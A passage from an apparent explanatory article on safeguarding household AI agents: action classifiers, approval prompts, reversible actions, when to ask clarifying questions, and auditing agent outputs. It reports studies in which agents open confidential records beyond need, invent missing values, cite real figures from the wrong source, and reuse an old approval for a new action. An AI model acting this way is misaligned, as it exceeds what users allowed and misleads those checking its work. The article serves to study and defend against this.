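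When harmful actions are rare, even a low rate of wrongful blocks can produce more false alarms than correct blocks. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. At the rates above, the classifier would stop about eight of them and also block about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. If each block produced a prompt, users would soon learn to override the blocks. Claude Code instead tells the agent to look for a safer approach, and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

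Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Together, the results suggest that the classifier is better than a person clicking through dozens of prompts, but they don't show that it is better than a person who reads one carefully. Anthropic advises against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

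One of the classifier's strictest rules also fits a medical claim poorly. In Claude Code, the classifier never approves sending the user's code or secrets to an outside destination. Filing a claim requires sending private records to the insurer, so an equivalent rule for household errands would need an exception that specifies which records the insurer may receive.

### Making mistakes easier to undo

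A harness can limit the agent to a reversible version of each action instead of judging each one. The simplest way is to let the agent save a draft but not send it. No information reaches the insurer until the user sends the draft, though this gives little protection if the user doesn't read it first. The harness also has to withhold the sending tool, because an instruction to write only drafts could disappear as Yue's did.

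An undo period delays an action so that the user can cancel it. Gmail's lasts at most 30 seconds, which is enough for someone who notices a wrong address just after clicking send, but not for someone whose agent sends email while they sleep. A harness could hold an emailed insurance claim until the evening, since an insurer rarely needs it within the hour. The delay helps only if the user sees a notice before it ends. If they miss it, the email is still sent, whereas a draft would remain unsent.

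Backups protect against deletion and unwanted changes, as long as the agent can't reach them. The gmail.modify permission also protects against deletion, since an agent can move messages to the bin, where they normally remain for 30 days, but can't delete them permanently. Neither protection can undo a disclosure, such as an agent sending a therapist's note to an insurer.

A spending limit caps a loss without anyone having to judge each purchase. Limits can also apply to other actions. A limit of ten deletions an hour would have given Yue time to reach her computer. In the medical claim example, a limit of one outgoing email would stop the agent from writing to the employer after sending the claim, but not before, so the harness should also restrict the recipient.

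### Which steps of the claim need approval

Whether a step needs approval depends mainly on whether the user can undo it and whether it affects anyone else:

| Step | Can the user undo it? | Who else is affected? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open emails and statements | No, the provider has already received them | People mentioned in them | Limit access beforehand |
| Write the table and a draft | Yes | Nobody | None |
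| Move receipts into a folder | Yes, with a record of the changes | Anyone who shares the drive | A backup |
| Delete emails or receipts | Only until the bin empties | Anyone who shares the drive | Block |
| Send the claim | No | The daughter and the insurer | Approval |
| Ask a clinic for a missing invoice | No | The clinic | Approval |
| Register on the insurer's website | Partly | A partner on the same policy | Approval |
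| Try a password found in an old email | No | The owner of the account | Block |
| Change the account that receives the payout | Only until the insurer pays | A partner on the same policy | Approval |

Not every irreversible step needs a prompt. The claim doesn't require the agent to delete anything or try passwords it finds, so the harness should refuse these actions without asking. Opening an email is also irreversible, but the user can't judge from a subject line whether the agent should read it, and they would stop paying attention over sixty such prompts. Limiting the agent to certain senders and dates protects them better. Prompts are most useful for steps that the task needs, that the user can't reverse, and that the user can judge from what is on the screen.

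An ordinary claim then needs one approval, just before the agent sends the email. A message to a clinic, a new account or a change of payout details would each require another approval. The user could also start by approving a short plan that lists where the agent will search and the single recipient it will write to. The rejection rates in Claude Code suggest that people would read such a plan more carefully than a series of small requests.

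The final screen should show the recipient's full address, the total, and the name of every attachment. The approval should apply only to that exact email, so if the agent later adds a file or changes the address, it must get approval again through the harness. This would prevent the agent from using an old approval for a new action, as Opus 5 did.

The approval screen should also name anyone else whose records are in the email. The user can agree to share their own physiotherapy records, but clicking "approve" doesn't give the daughter any say in whether her therapy bill is shared. If she is old enough to have a view, the user may want to talk to her before sending the claim.

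## When an agent should ask the user instead of proceeding

An approval prompt lets the user stop an action the agent has already chosen. If the agent chose badly because the request left out information it needed, a question at the start would have helped more. Such a request is an underspecified task, and it can still sound complete. For example, "Find this year's medical expenses and send a claim to my insurer" leaves unclear whether "this year" means the calendar year or the policy year, and whether the agent may open the therapist's emails.

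### What a request can leave out

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sort missing information into goals, inputs, constraints and context:

| Missing information | What the agent doesn't know | Example from the medical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What result to produce | Whether "sort out my medical expenses" means a claim or a table for the tax return |
| Input | Where to find what it needs | Which of two bank accounts paid the clinics |
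| Constraint | Which rules limit the work | Whether it may open the therapist's emails |
| Context | What the user's words refer to | Which insurer "my insurer" is, if the family has two |

Researchers use these words differently. For Pu and colleagues, constraints are mostly limits and filters, such as a budget or a date range, so the choice between calendar year and policy year would be a constraint. In *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), constraints are rules about what the agent may do and which data it may access, and "context" includes the inputs. The *AM-Bench* meaning of "constraint" matters more for privacy.

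### The value of an answer

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to save the user more than the interruption costs. The value of an answer is the expected loss from the best action the agent could take now, minus the expected loss once it knows the answer:

V = min over *a* of E[L(*a*)] − E[min over *a* of E[L(*a*) | answer]]

Here *a* is an action, L(*a*) is the loss it causes, and E is the average over everything the user might have meant. The agent should ask if V is greater than the loss from interrupting the user.

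Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the user means the calendar year and a 20% chance that they mean the policy year. Claiming for the wrong year would cost the user $400, because a deadline would pass before anyone noticed. Without asking, the agent's best choice is the calendar year, with an expected loss of 0.2 × $400 = $80. A correct answer from the user would eliminate that loss, and an interruption costs $10, so the agent should ask. It should ask even if the chance of error were only 3%, since the break-even point is $10 ÷ $400, or 2.5%.

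Uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask. The agent may have no idea whether the user wants the table sorted by date or by clinic, which gives it a 50% chance of guessing wrong. But if the wrong order would bother the user only as much as losing a dollar, the answer is worth only 50 cents on average.

The value of the answer also depends on how easily the user can correct a mistake. If the agent only drafts the claim, and correcting the year takes $15 worth of effort, the answer is worth 0.2 × $15 = $3, and the agent should proceed. This assumes the user notices the mistake. If they miss it half the time, the expected loss is 0.2 × (0.5 × $15 + 0.5 × $400) = $41.50, and the agent should ask.

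*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calculates whether a question is worth asking. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The agent then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much better it could act after each one, and compares this with acting immediately. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did slightly better than an agent that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, it often chose to act first. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt this way, and they asked fewer questions the longer they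 reasoned.

### When the answer may be in the user's files

The agent might find the policy year in a document on the cloud drive. Suppose a search costs $1 in computing and delay and has a 70% chance of finding the answer. Searching first and asking the user only if the search fails then costs an average of $1 + 0.3 × $10 = $4, compared with $10 for asking immediately.

This calculation leaves out privacy. The search may open years of letters from the insurer, including some about the daughter's therapy, and the provider receives everything the agent opens. If that exposure costs the user an amount *v*, searching first costs $4 + *v*, so it is better only if *v* is less than $6. In general, the agent should search first only if the cost of the search, including privacy, is less than its chance of success multiplied by the cost of asking. Few people could put a price on the exposure, but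 many could say whether they would rather answer one question than have the agent read the letters. The daughter also loses privacy, although the agent saves only her parent's time.

A search can also find the wrong answer, for example in an outdated policy document. If this happens in 5% of the searches that find an answer, it adds 0.7 × 0.05 × $400 = $14 to the expected loss, and asking is better even if the search causes no loss of privacy.

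Current agents don't seem to give privacy much weight when deciding whether to ask the user or proceed. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler et al., 2026) gave agents 55 invented tasks that each lacked one fact. The agent could get the same answer from the user, a public source or a confidential record. In one task, an agent booking a ride from the airport needed the arrival terminal. It could find this on a public flight-tracking page or in the user's travel account, which also contained passport details.

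Across five open-weight models, agents opened a confidential record in 30% of the runs in which they obtained the fact they needed and finished the task. When the instructions said that the user couldn't respond, the rate rose to 45%. The most careful model went from 10% to 42%, so much of its caution depended on having someone to ask. This is a concern for agents that work overnight. Telling agents to protect privacy lowered the original 30% rate only to 28.9%. Labelling each source by how intrusive it was lowered it to 22.7%, and doing both lowered it to 15%. The models were fairly small, so stronger agents may behave differently.

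*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a form has a field for information the user didn't provide, agents tend to look for it in private sources they can access instead of asking the user or leaving the field blank.

### Searching again or asking

If a search fails, the agent has to decide whether to try again. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, worked out the best policy for an agent that can do nothing else until it has the answer. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is in the files at all, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

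q(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*)

Each failed search makes it more likely that the files don't contain the answer, so the next search is less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the files contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success, which falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two.

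The best policy has two thresholds. One is the number of failed searches after which the agent should ask. The other is the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. While the user is unavailable, another search is worthwhile only if

q(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*

where η is the cost of the user's time to answer, *w* is the cost of each period of delay, *a* is the chance that the user is available in a given period, and *c* is the cost of a search. In Wang and colleagues' example, η and *w* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1. A waiting agent should then stop after five failed searches. When it should ask depends on the cost of notifying the user. If this is 1.5 or less, it should ask immediately, but if it is 8, it should wait until three searches have failed.

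Wang and colleagues include only computing and tool use in *c*, the penalty for each search. If each search also carries a privacy penalty of 0.5, *c* rises to 0.6, and under the same formula the waiting agent should stop after two failures instead of five. If the privacy penalty is 1, the agent shouldn't search at all while it waits.

An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because the user can reply while it continues. For example, it could ask about the policy year and add up the dentist's invoices while it waits. Wang and colleagues also show that letting an agent withdraw a question once it finds the answer can lead it to ask sooner and can lower the total cost, even though the user answers more questions. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore not a good measure of its quality.

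The policy assumes that the agent knows these probabilities and that any answer it finds is correct. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a mailbox, so the thresholds are more useful as a guide for designers than as numbers to program into an agent.

### How often agents ask

Pu and colleagues created 285 underspecified tasks by deleting one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could generally handle. They gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. In one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of three attempts when it had full instructions. With information missing, it solved 47% when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could.

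To see whether agents consider the cost of interrupting someone, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was and ran 300 trials with each description:

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions asked | Gain in task score from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
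| A busy executive, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

Compared with the waiting user, the busy executive got 53% fewer questions but lost only about a third of the benefit, so the agent seems to have dropped the less useful questions first. Agents asked 0.99 questions per trial when the user was waiting and the task always failed without the missing information. They asked 0.22 when the user was a busy executive and they could reliably guess the information. This difference, the largest between conditions, reflects both how busy the user was and how much the agent needed the missing information. If someone with a medical claim casually says "don't bother me with details", the agent may guess more often.

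A personal agent also has to distinguish between what it can infer from the user's history and what only the user knows. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested this with 130 phone tasks for an invented user with 3,051 past activities. For example, the history shows which restaurant the user usually books, but not how many people are coming tomorrow. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. It asked for about 44% of the details that only the user could supply, compared with about 11% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

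Requiring a separate clarification phase led agents to ask for more of what they needed and complete more tasks correctly, but a larger share of their questions were unnecessary.

### Why agents rarely ask about access

Agents ask least about the constraints that protect private data. Huang and colleagues took 48 tasks and wrote six versions of each, in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran every combination of five models and four harnesses three times on each version and on the full instructions, 20,160 runs in total. With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of tasks and followed the rules in 98.7% of runs.

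| Problem with the instructions | Agent asked | Task completed | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Missing context, including inputs | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Missing constraint | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

A likely reason is that a missing constraint, unlike a missing goal, doesn't interrupt the agent's work. An agent that doesn't know what to produce has to guess or ask, but one that doesn't know the therapist's emails are off limits can open them and finish the claim without running into a problem that would prompt a question.

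The researchers removed rules from the request and then judged agents by those rules, so the 4.7% doesn't mean that agents ignored rules they had seen. In one example, the new wording also encouraged the agent to use any extra material that seemed useful, which may have discouraged questions. But agents asked almost as rarely when the request still contained a vague rule, and users often give vague rules.

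The agents received no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they substituted that agent's average result under full instructions. When the goal was missing, this raised the share of runs that completed the task and followed the rules from 12.5% to 36.6%. When a constraint was missing, the share rose only from zero to 3.2%, because the agents had rarely asked.

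The harness considerably affected how often agents asked the user. Agents running in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, while the other three harnesses averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%. A developer may therefore be able to get an agent to ask more often without changing the model.

### When an answer comes too late

An answer helps less once the agent has done work that depends on it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in more than 6,000 runs, using four models and 84 of Pu and colleagues' task variants. Instead of letting the agents ask questions, the researchers inserted the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the same model needed with full instructions. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

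| Missing information and type of task | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tasks with tools | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| Input, short tasks with tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% |
| Goal, repairing code | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% |
| Input, repairing code | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% |
| Constraint, repairing code | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 68% |

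Asking early is a sound rule, but the exact deadline depends on the task. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the work, while clarifying inputs keeps its value until about halfway. The conclusion about goals rests mainly on tasks of 6 to 20 steps, where the benefit fell from 38 percentage points at 10% to 10 points at 30%, so the best time to ask was during the first step or two. The conclusion about inputs is weaker, since in the same tasks the benefit of clarifying them was only three points at 30% and 50%. In code repair, late answers of every kind still helped. In office tasks, clarifying the goal had no reliable effect at any point, perhaps because agents seldom succeeded even with full instructions.

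The researchers explain the decline with a simple limit. If C(*t*) is the share of the work done by time *t* that depends on the missing information, then

value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(*t*))

The limit assumes that the agent can't undo this work. In practice, it can rebuild a table for a different year with some extra work, but it can't take back an email that the provider has already received. A rule about which emails the agent may open therefore stops protecting an email as soon as the agent opens it, which could be in the first minute. The experiments measured only whether agents finished their tasks, not this loss.

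On their own, agents asked the user late or not at all. In another 300 sessions on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An agent that waits until halfway through a medical claim to ask could already have opened most of the sixty emails.

### Training agents to clarify

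Developers can train a model to ask better questions. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues did this for image generation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description. It earned a reward based on the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description.

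Training raised the share of hidden details the model recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% when it could ask one question per detail. Training made no real difference when the model couldn't ask anything, so the model had learned to ask better questions and not just to guess better. The researchers then had 76 people try to recreate photographs in 456 sessions. Participants answered an average of 2.81 questions with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the trained model's images matched the photographs more closely. Its questions were longer, but its sessions were about a minute and a half shorter.

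The method would need changes for a medical claim. The reward gave every hidden detail equal weight, but an answer's value depends on the loss it prevents. An agent trained this way might ask about the order of the table's columns as readily as it asks whether it may send a diagnosis. The trained model also stopped asking too early when it could decide how many questions to ask. Participants had the photograph in front of them, whereas someone filing a claim may not know which policy year applies.

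### The case for autonomy and the case for asking

People delegate a claim to avoid thinking about it, so an agent that asks about every receipt gives the work back to them. In Ning and colleagues' tests, 23% to 40% of agents' questions were irrelevant, repeated or about something the agent could have inferred from the user's history. Frequent questions could also make users careless, as frequent approval prompts do. If the user will check a draft carefully, the agent can often make a sensible guess and let them correct it.

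The main argument for asking is that a wrong guess often looks like a right one. In the phone tasks, Opus 5's actions usually worked, but many were not what the user wanted. Similarly, a claim for the wrong year may contain genuine bills and a correct total. Guessing is also more dangerous when the agent can search private files to support its guess.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent can judge its own uncertainty. In the policy year example, if the agent puts the chance of error at 20%, it should ask. If it wrongly puts the chance at 1%, the user's answer appears to be worth only $4, so under the same rule it should proceed. The rule can't help if the agent doesn't notice that something is missing, and AM-Bench suggests that agents often fail to notice missing constraints.

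It is reasonable to let the agent decide when to ask about goals and inputs, as long as the user can still correct the result. But the evidence is against relying on the agent to ask about rules for private data, so the user or the harness has to raise those questions.

### What to settle before granting access

A question should come before access if the agent is unlikely to ask it, if the answer loses its value once the agent starts reading, or if the agent would have to search private files to find the answer. For the medical claim, this leaves four questions:

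| Question | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|
| Which senders, folders and accounts may the agent open? | The provider receives each document as soon as the agent opens it |
| What may the insurer receive, and about which family members? | The agent can finish the claim without noticing that it shared too much |
| Should the agent send a claim or only draft one, to which insurer and for which year? | Almost all the later work depends on this |
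| What should the agent do if it needs an answer and the user is away? | Agents open more confidential records when they can't ask |

Huang and colleagues advise users to state the permitted actions and data access first, then the result they want, and then the inputs. Few users will think of all this themselves, so the harness could present the four questions as a short form before it connects any account. It should keep the questions separate, since Pu and colleagues found that the most common fault in agents' questions was packing several into one. The harness can then turn the answers about access and recipients into narrow permissions, which hold even if the model stops following them. For the last question, a safe default is to leave the item blank and continue with the rest of the claim.

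Other questions can wait because the user can't answer them until the agent has looked through the documents. The user may not know that a pharmacy receipt is missing, or that a card payment to an unfamiliar company was for physiotherapy. The agent can collect such questions while it works and ask them together when it shows the draft. If it needs to look somewhere the user hasn't allowed, it should ask first.

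## How to check an agent's answer against the documents

Suppose the agent had suitable access, asked the right questions, and now shows the user a draft claim with a table of 80 bills and a total. The user delegated the job because they couldn't read everything, so a check helps only if it takes much less effort than redoing the work. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes this a condition for calling a research agent auditable. A reviewer must be able to verify the agent's statements with far less effort than it took to produce them, using only the answer, a record of where each statement came from, and the cited sources.

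Strong models still make mistakes with long documents. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported results on GDP.pdf, a benchmark that draws on 4,592 pages of professional documents. The best model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2% of the tasks. Missing one criterion fails a task, so many of the failed answers were probably mostly right, and a mostly right answer is hard to check by reading it through.

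### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example from the medical claim | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented item | A pharmacy purchase that no document records | Look for the document behind the line |
| Wrong figure | $48 instead of $84 | Compare the amount with the receipt |
| Real figure tied to the wrong source | The daughter's $120 session listed as the user's physiotherapy | Compare the name, date and treatment as well as the amount |
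| Omission | A photographed receipt in a folder the agent never opened | Search outside the table |

The user can find errors other than omissions by comparing the lines of the table with the documents. If the agent never found a receipt, the table has no line for it, so even a careful check of all 80 lines would miss it.

### How often models guess

An agent can invent an item or a figure because it guesses when it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

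hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

A rate of 50% therefore means that when the model didn't have the correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

The rates differ widely between models. The lowest in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later rise to 59% may be partly because, in October, Artificial Analysis removed test questions that had become too easy.

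A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79%, and has a net score of 67. If that score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of all questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly.

These questions test what a model remembers without documents, so the rates don't carry over directly to an agent with a receipt in its context. A small test by Earn Honest Dollar, a marketplace where AI agents sell services to one another, comes closer. *Calling the AI bluff* used pairs of web pages made to differ in one row. One page showed the requested value and the other didn't, but both contained a misleading alternative, such as an old price. When the value was missing, 16 models invented one 70.7%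 of the time. When they were told to leave missing fields empty and not to guess, they invented a value 20.2% of the time.

The company ran each model only once, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. But the instruction takes little effort to add, and an empty cell shows the user where to look. If the date on a pharmacy receipt has faded, "date not legible" is much more useful than a plausible guess.

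### Checking one statement at a time

A line such as "Physiotherapy, 14 March, $85, paid by card" contains several facts, and some can be right while others are wrong. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) splits an answer into the smallest statements that can be verified separately. In its example, a sentence giving a company's revenue and net income becomes two statements, each with its own amount and period. The physiotherapy line would become the statements that the session took place on 14 March, that it cost $85, and that the user paid by card.

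The software then links each claim to a passage. The link should lead to the exact line, since a link to a whole twelve-page bank statement saves the user little work. Next, a person or a program tests whether the passage supports the claim. An invoice for $85 shows the price, but the user needs the card record or a receipt to confirm the payment. Saxena and colleagues check each number's value, unit and scale, which would catch an agent that copied 85 euros as 85 dollars.

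Separate checks matter because an answer can be convincing as a whole and still contain wrong details. Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* describes this problem in a test of medical record analysis, where models grade other models' answers. Some graders, including Claude Opus 4.8, often passed answers that were about right overall but wrong in individual details. Wisedocs, which sells software for reviewing such records, now instructs the graders to check each date, visit number and conclusion against the source. A person who glances at a tidy table of bills could easily miss the same kind of error.

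Saxena and colleagues' system found no support for 12.6% of 23,093 statements from a financial agent, and none for 30.4% of 3,082 statements checked against Wikipedia. These percentages aren't error rates, because the system probably labelled many true statements as unsupported when its search missed the evidence. The search put a supporting passage among its top five results 91.3% of the time for the financial agent but only 72.7% of the time for Wikipedia. The judgments also came from a model, and the researchers haven't yet compared them with people's.

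Once the lines are right, ordinary code should add them up, because a spreadsheet adds 80 amounts correctly every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The spreadsheet can also flag lines with the same amount and nearby dates. These may be duplicates, such as one dentist visit that the agent counted as both an invoice and a card payment, but the user has to decide, since two physiotherapy sessions in a week can cost the same.

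### Real numbers from the wrong source

Searching the documents for a figure often fails to catch an error, because the figure may be there but refer to something else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied research papers that AI agents had written for a public benchmark, which also released the agents' result files. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that weren't results. Of the remaining 211 numbers, 158 came from the source that the agent's paper described, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 were not in the files at all.

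After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong source. Even the missing ones may not be inventions, because an agent can calculate a value without saving it. The errors followed patterns that could also occur in a medical claim:

| Error in the research papers | Possible equivalent in the medical claim |
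|---|---|
| A measure of spread reported as an average | The price before a discount reported as the amount paid |
| The old method's result reported for the new method | The daughter's bill listed as the user's |
| One run reported as the average of several | One instalment listed as the full bill |
| A running time reported as a result | An invoice number read as an amount |

Searching the documents for a number can't show whether the agent has misstated what the number refers to. In one case, a paper described 0.1000 as a result, and the value appeared 24 times in an agent's files, but the closest match was a setting. A year of bank statements poses the same problem, since a $40 charge could be for a prescription, a taxi or a dinner.

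Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It calculates a score for each possible source:

score = shared words / √(different words in the two places together × words around the number in the paper)

The checker then repeats the comparison with ten nearby false values. For a bill of $84.50, these would include $84.48 and $84.52. The checker certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every false value. This guards against a match that occurs only because the files are full of similar numbers. The researchers compared the checker with a plain search and with Claude Opus 5.5, which received the three closest matches for each number:

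| Method | Correctly sourced numbers it accepted | Unsupported numbers it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere | 100% | 94% |
| Checker | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |

The researchers deliberately chose a sample with many numbers that the checker had certified. Across all the numbers in the papers, the checker would certify only about a third of the correctly sourced ones. The two stronger methods work best together. When tested on numbers that the researchers hadn't used to adjust any of the methods, the two agreed in accepting 52, of which 51 were correct.

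A number that fails the check is often right. The researchers estimate that 57% of the numbers the checker didn't certify in one sample, and 72% in the other, had the correct source. If software can't match a line in the medical claim to a receipt, the user should open the document before deleting the line, or they may lose money the insurer owes them.

Checking only the most prominent figures can also mislead. The benchmark's own grader rated Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 63% in Sol's. The grader examined only a few main results in each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reported those correctly while many of its other numbers were harder to trace, though they haven't confirmed this. Similarly, a user who checks only that a total looks plausible learns little about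 the 80 lines beneath it.

The study covers a single benchmark, and scientific result files contain far more near-identical numbers than a household's receipts do. The 81% is therefore a poor guide to what share of an agent's mistakes in a medical claim would be of each type. However, a plain search fails for the same reason on both kinds of document.

### Documents cited and documents that shaped the answer

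Even a correct citation may not identify the document that determined the answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) tests this by removing one document at a time and rerunning the model. If the answer or its citations change enough, the document counts as influential, whether or not the model cited it.

In one study's worked example, a small model received ten passages and had to say whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two passages. Removing one of these changed the output substantially, but removing the other had little effect by the study's standard. Of the eight passages the model hadn't cited, seven also counted as influential.

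This is a single example, and the measure may exaggerate a passage's influence because it depends mostly on how many words change. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any passage changed the wording of the answer. Some of the seven may have affected only the phrasing. The researchers didn't run the removal test on their full set of 7,405 questions because each would have needed eleven runs. On that set, the model scored 71.55% for citing the right documents but only 53.53% for correct answers, so a good citation is weak evidence that the answer is right.

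For the medical claim, the distinction matters most for the rules that the agent applied. Every line of the table might cite a genuine receipt, even if an outdated policy summary led the agent to leave out all dental work. That summary wouldn't appear in the table. Testing sixty emails one by one would take 61 runs, but the user could ask the agent for a short list of the rules it used and the source of each, though that list could be incomplete too. If the user suspects a particular document, one more run without it would show whether the table changes.

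### Four measures of auditability

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easily someone can check an answer. The last column applies them to an invented table with 80 lines:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Statements with a complete path to a source / all statements | 72 of 80 lines, or 90% |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the statement / all citations | 75 of 100 citations, or 75% |
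| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the answer reports / all such conflicts | 1 of 4 conflicts, or 25% |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a statement | 1 minute per line |

Coverage is the easiest measure to improve and can mislead on its own, because an agent that attaches some document to every line scores 100%. Soundness measures whether those documents support the lines. Because this takes judgment, the researchers propose using software to estimate how strongly a source supports a statement, and counting the statement as supported if the estimate is above a threshold. The threshold for a medical claim should be strict, since an email confirming an appointment looks a lot like evidence that the user paid for it.

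Contradiction transparency covers cases where documents conflict, such as a clinic's invoice for $150 and a card payment of $120. The clinic may have given a discount, or the user may still owe $30. If the agent picks one figure without mentioning the other, the user won't know there is a discrepancy, even though they could explain it in seconds. Only someone who already knows all the conflicts can calculate this measure, so it suits developers testing an agent on prepared documents better than users checking their own claim.

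Audit effort shows whether the check is worth doing. At one minute per line, checking the whole table takes 80 minutes, which may still be less time than finding the receipts by hand. Links that open the right document at the right line could reduce this to perhaps 20 seconds per line, or 27 minutes in total. Rasheed and colleagues argue that a log of the agent's actions isn't enough for this kind of check, because it can show that the agent opened an invoice but not how the invoice supports a particular line.

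The four measures come from a position paper whose only scores are for a constructed example with three statements and four sources. The measures also cover only the statements in the answer and the sources the agent retrieved, so a table that leaves out twenty bills can get a perfect score on all four measures.

### What a clean sample shows

When a table is too long to check in full, the user can check a random sample. If a share *p* of all lines is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen lines are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

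(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Lines checked, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Even if sixty receipts show no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 5%. If one of the sixty is wrong, that upper limit rises to about 7.7%. Checking ten receipts, which is probably more than most people would do, can't rule out errors in a quarter of the lines, even if all ten are correct.

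The formula assumes that the sample comes from a much larger collection, such as several years of business expenses. In a table of 80 lines, checking 60 leaves only 20 unchecked. If three lines were wrong, the chance that all three were among those 20 would be 20/80 × 19/79 × 18/78, or 1.4%. For two wrong lines it would be 6.0%, so the 95% bound is two wrong lines out of 80, or 2.5%. For a table this short, the user may as well check the last 20 lines too.

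A spreadsheet should choose the lines at random. If the agent chooses them, it may pick those with the clearest receipts. The formula also treats a $5 mistake and a $5,000 mistake alike. The user can deal with this by checking every large bill and sampling only the small ones.

### Finding what the agent left out

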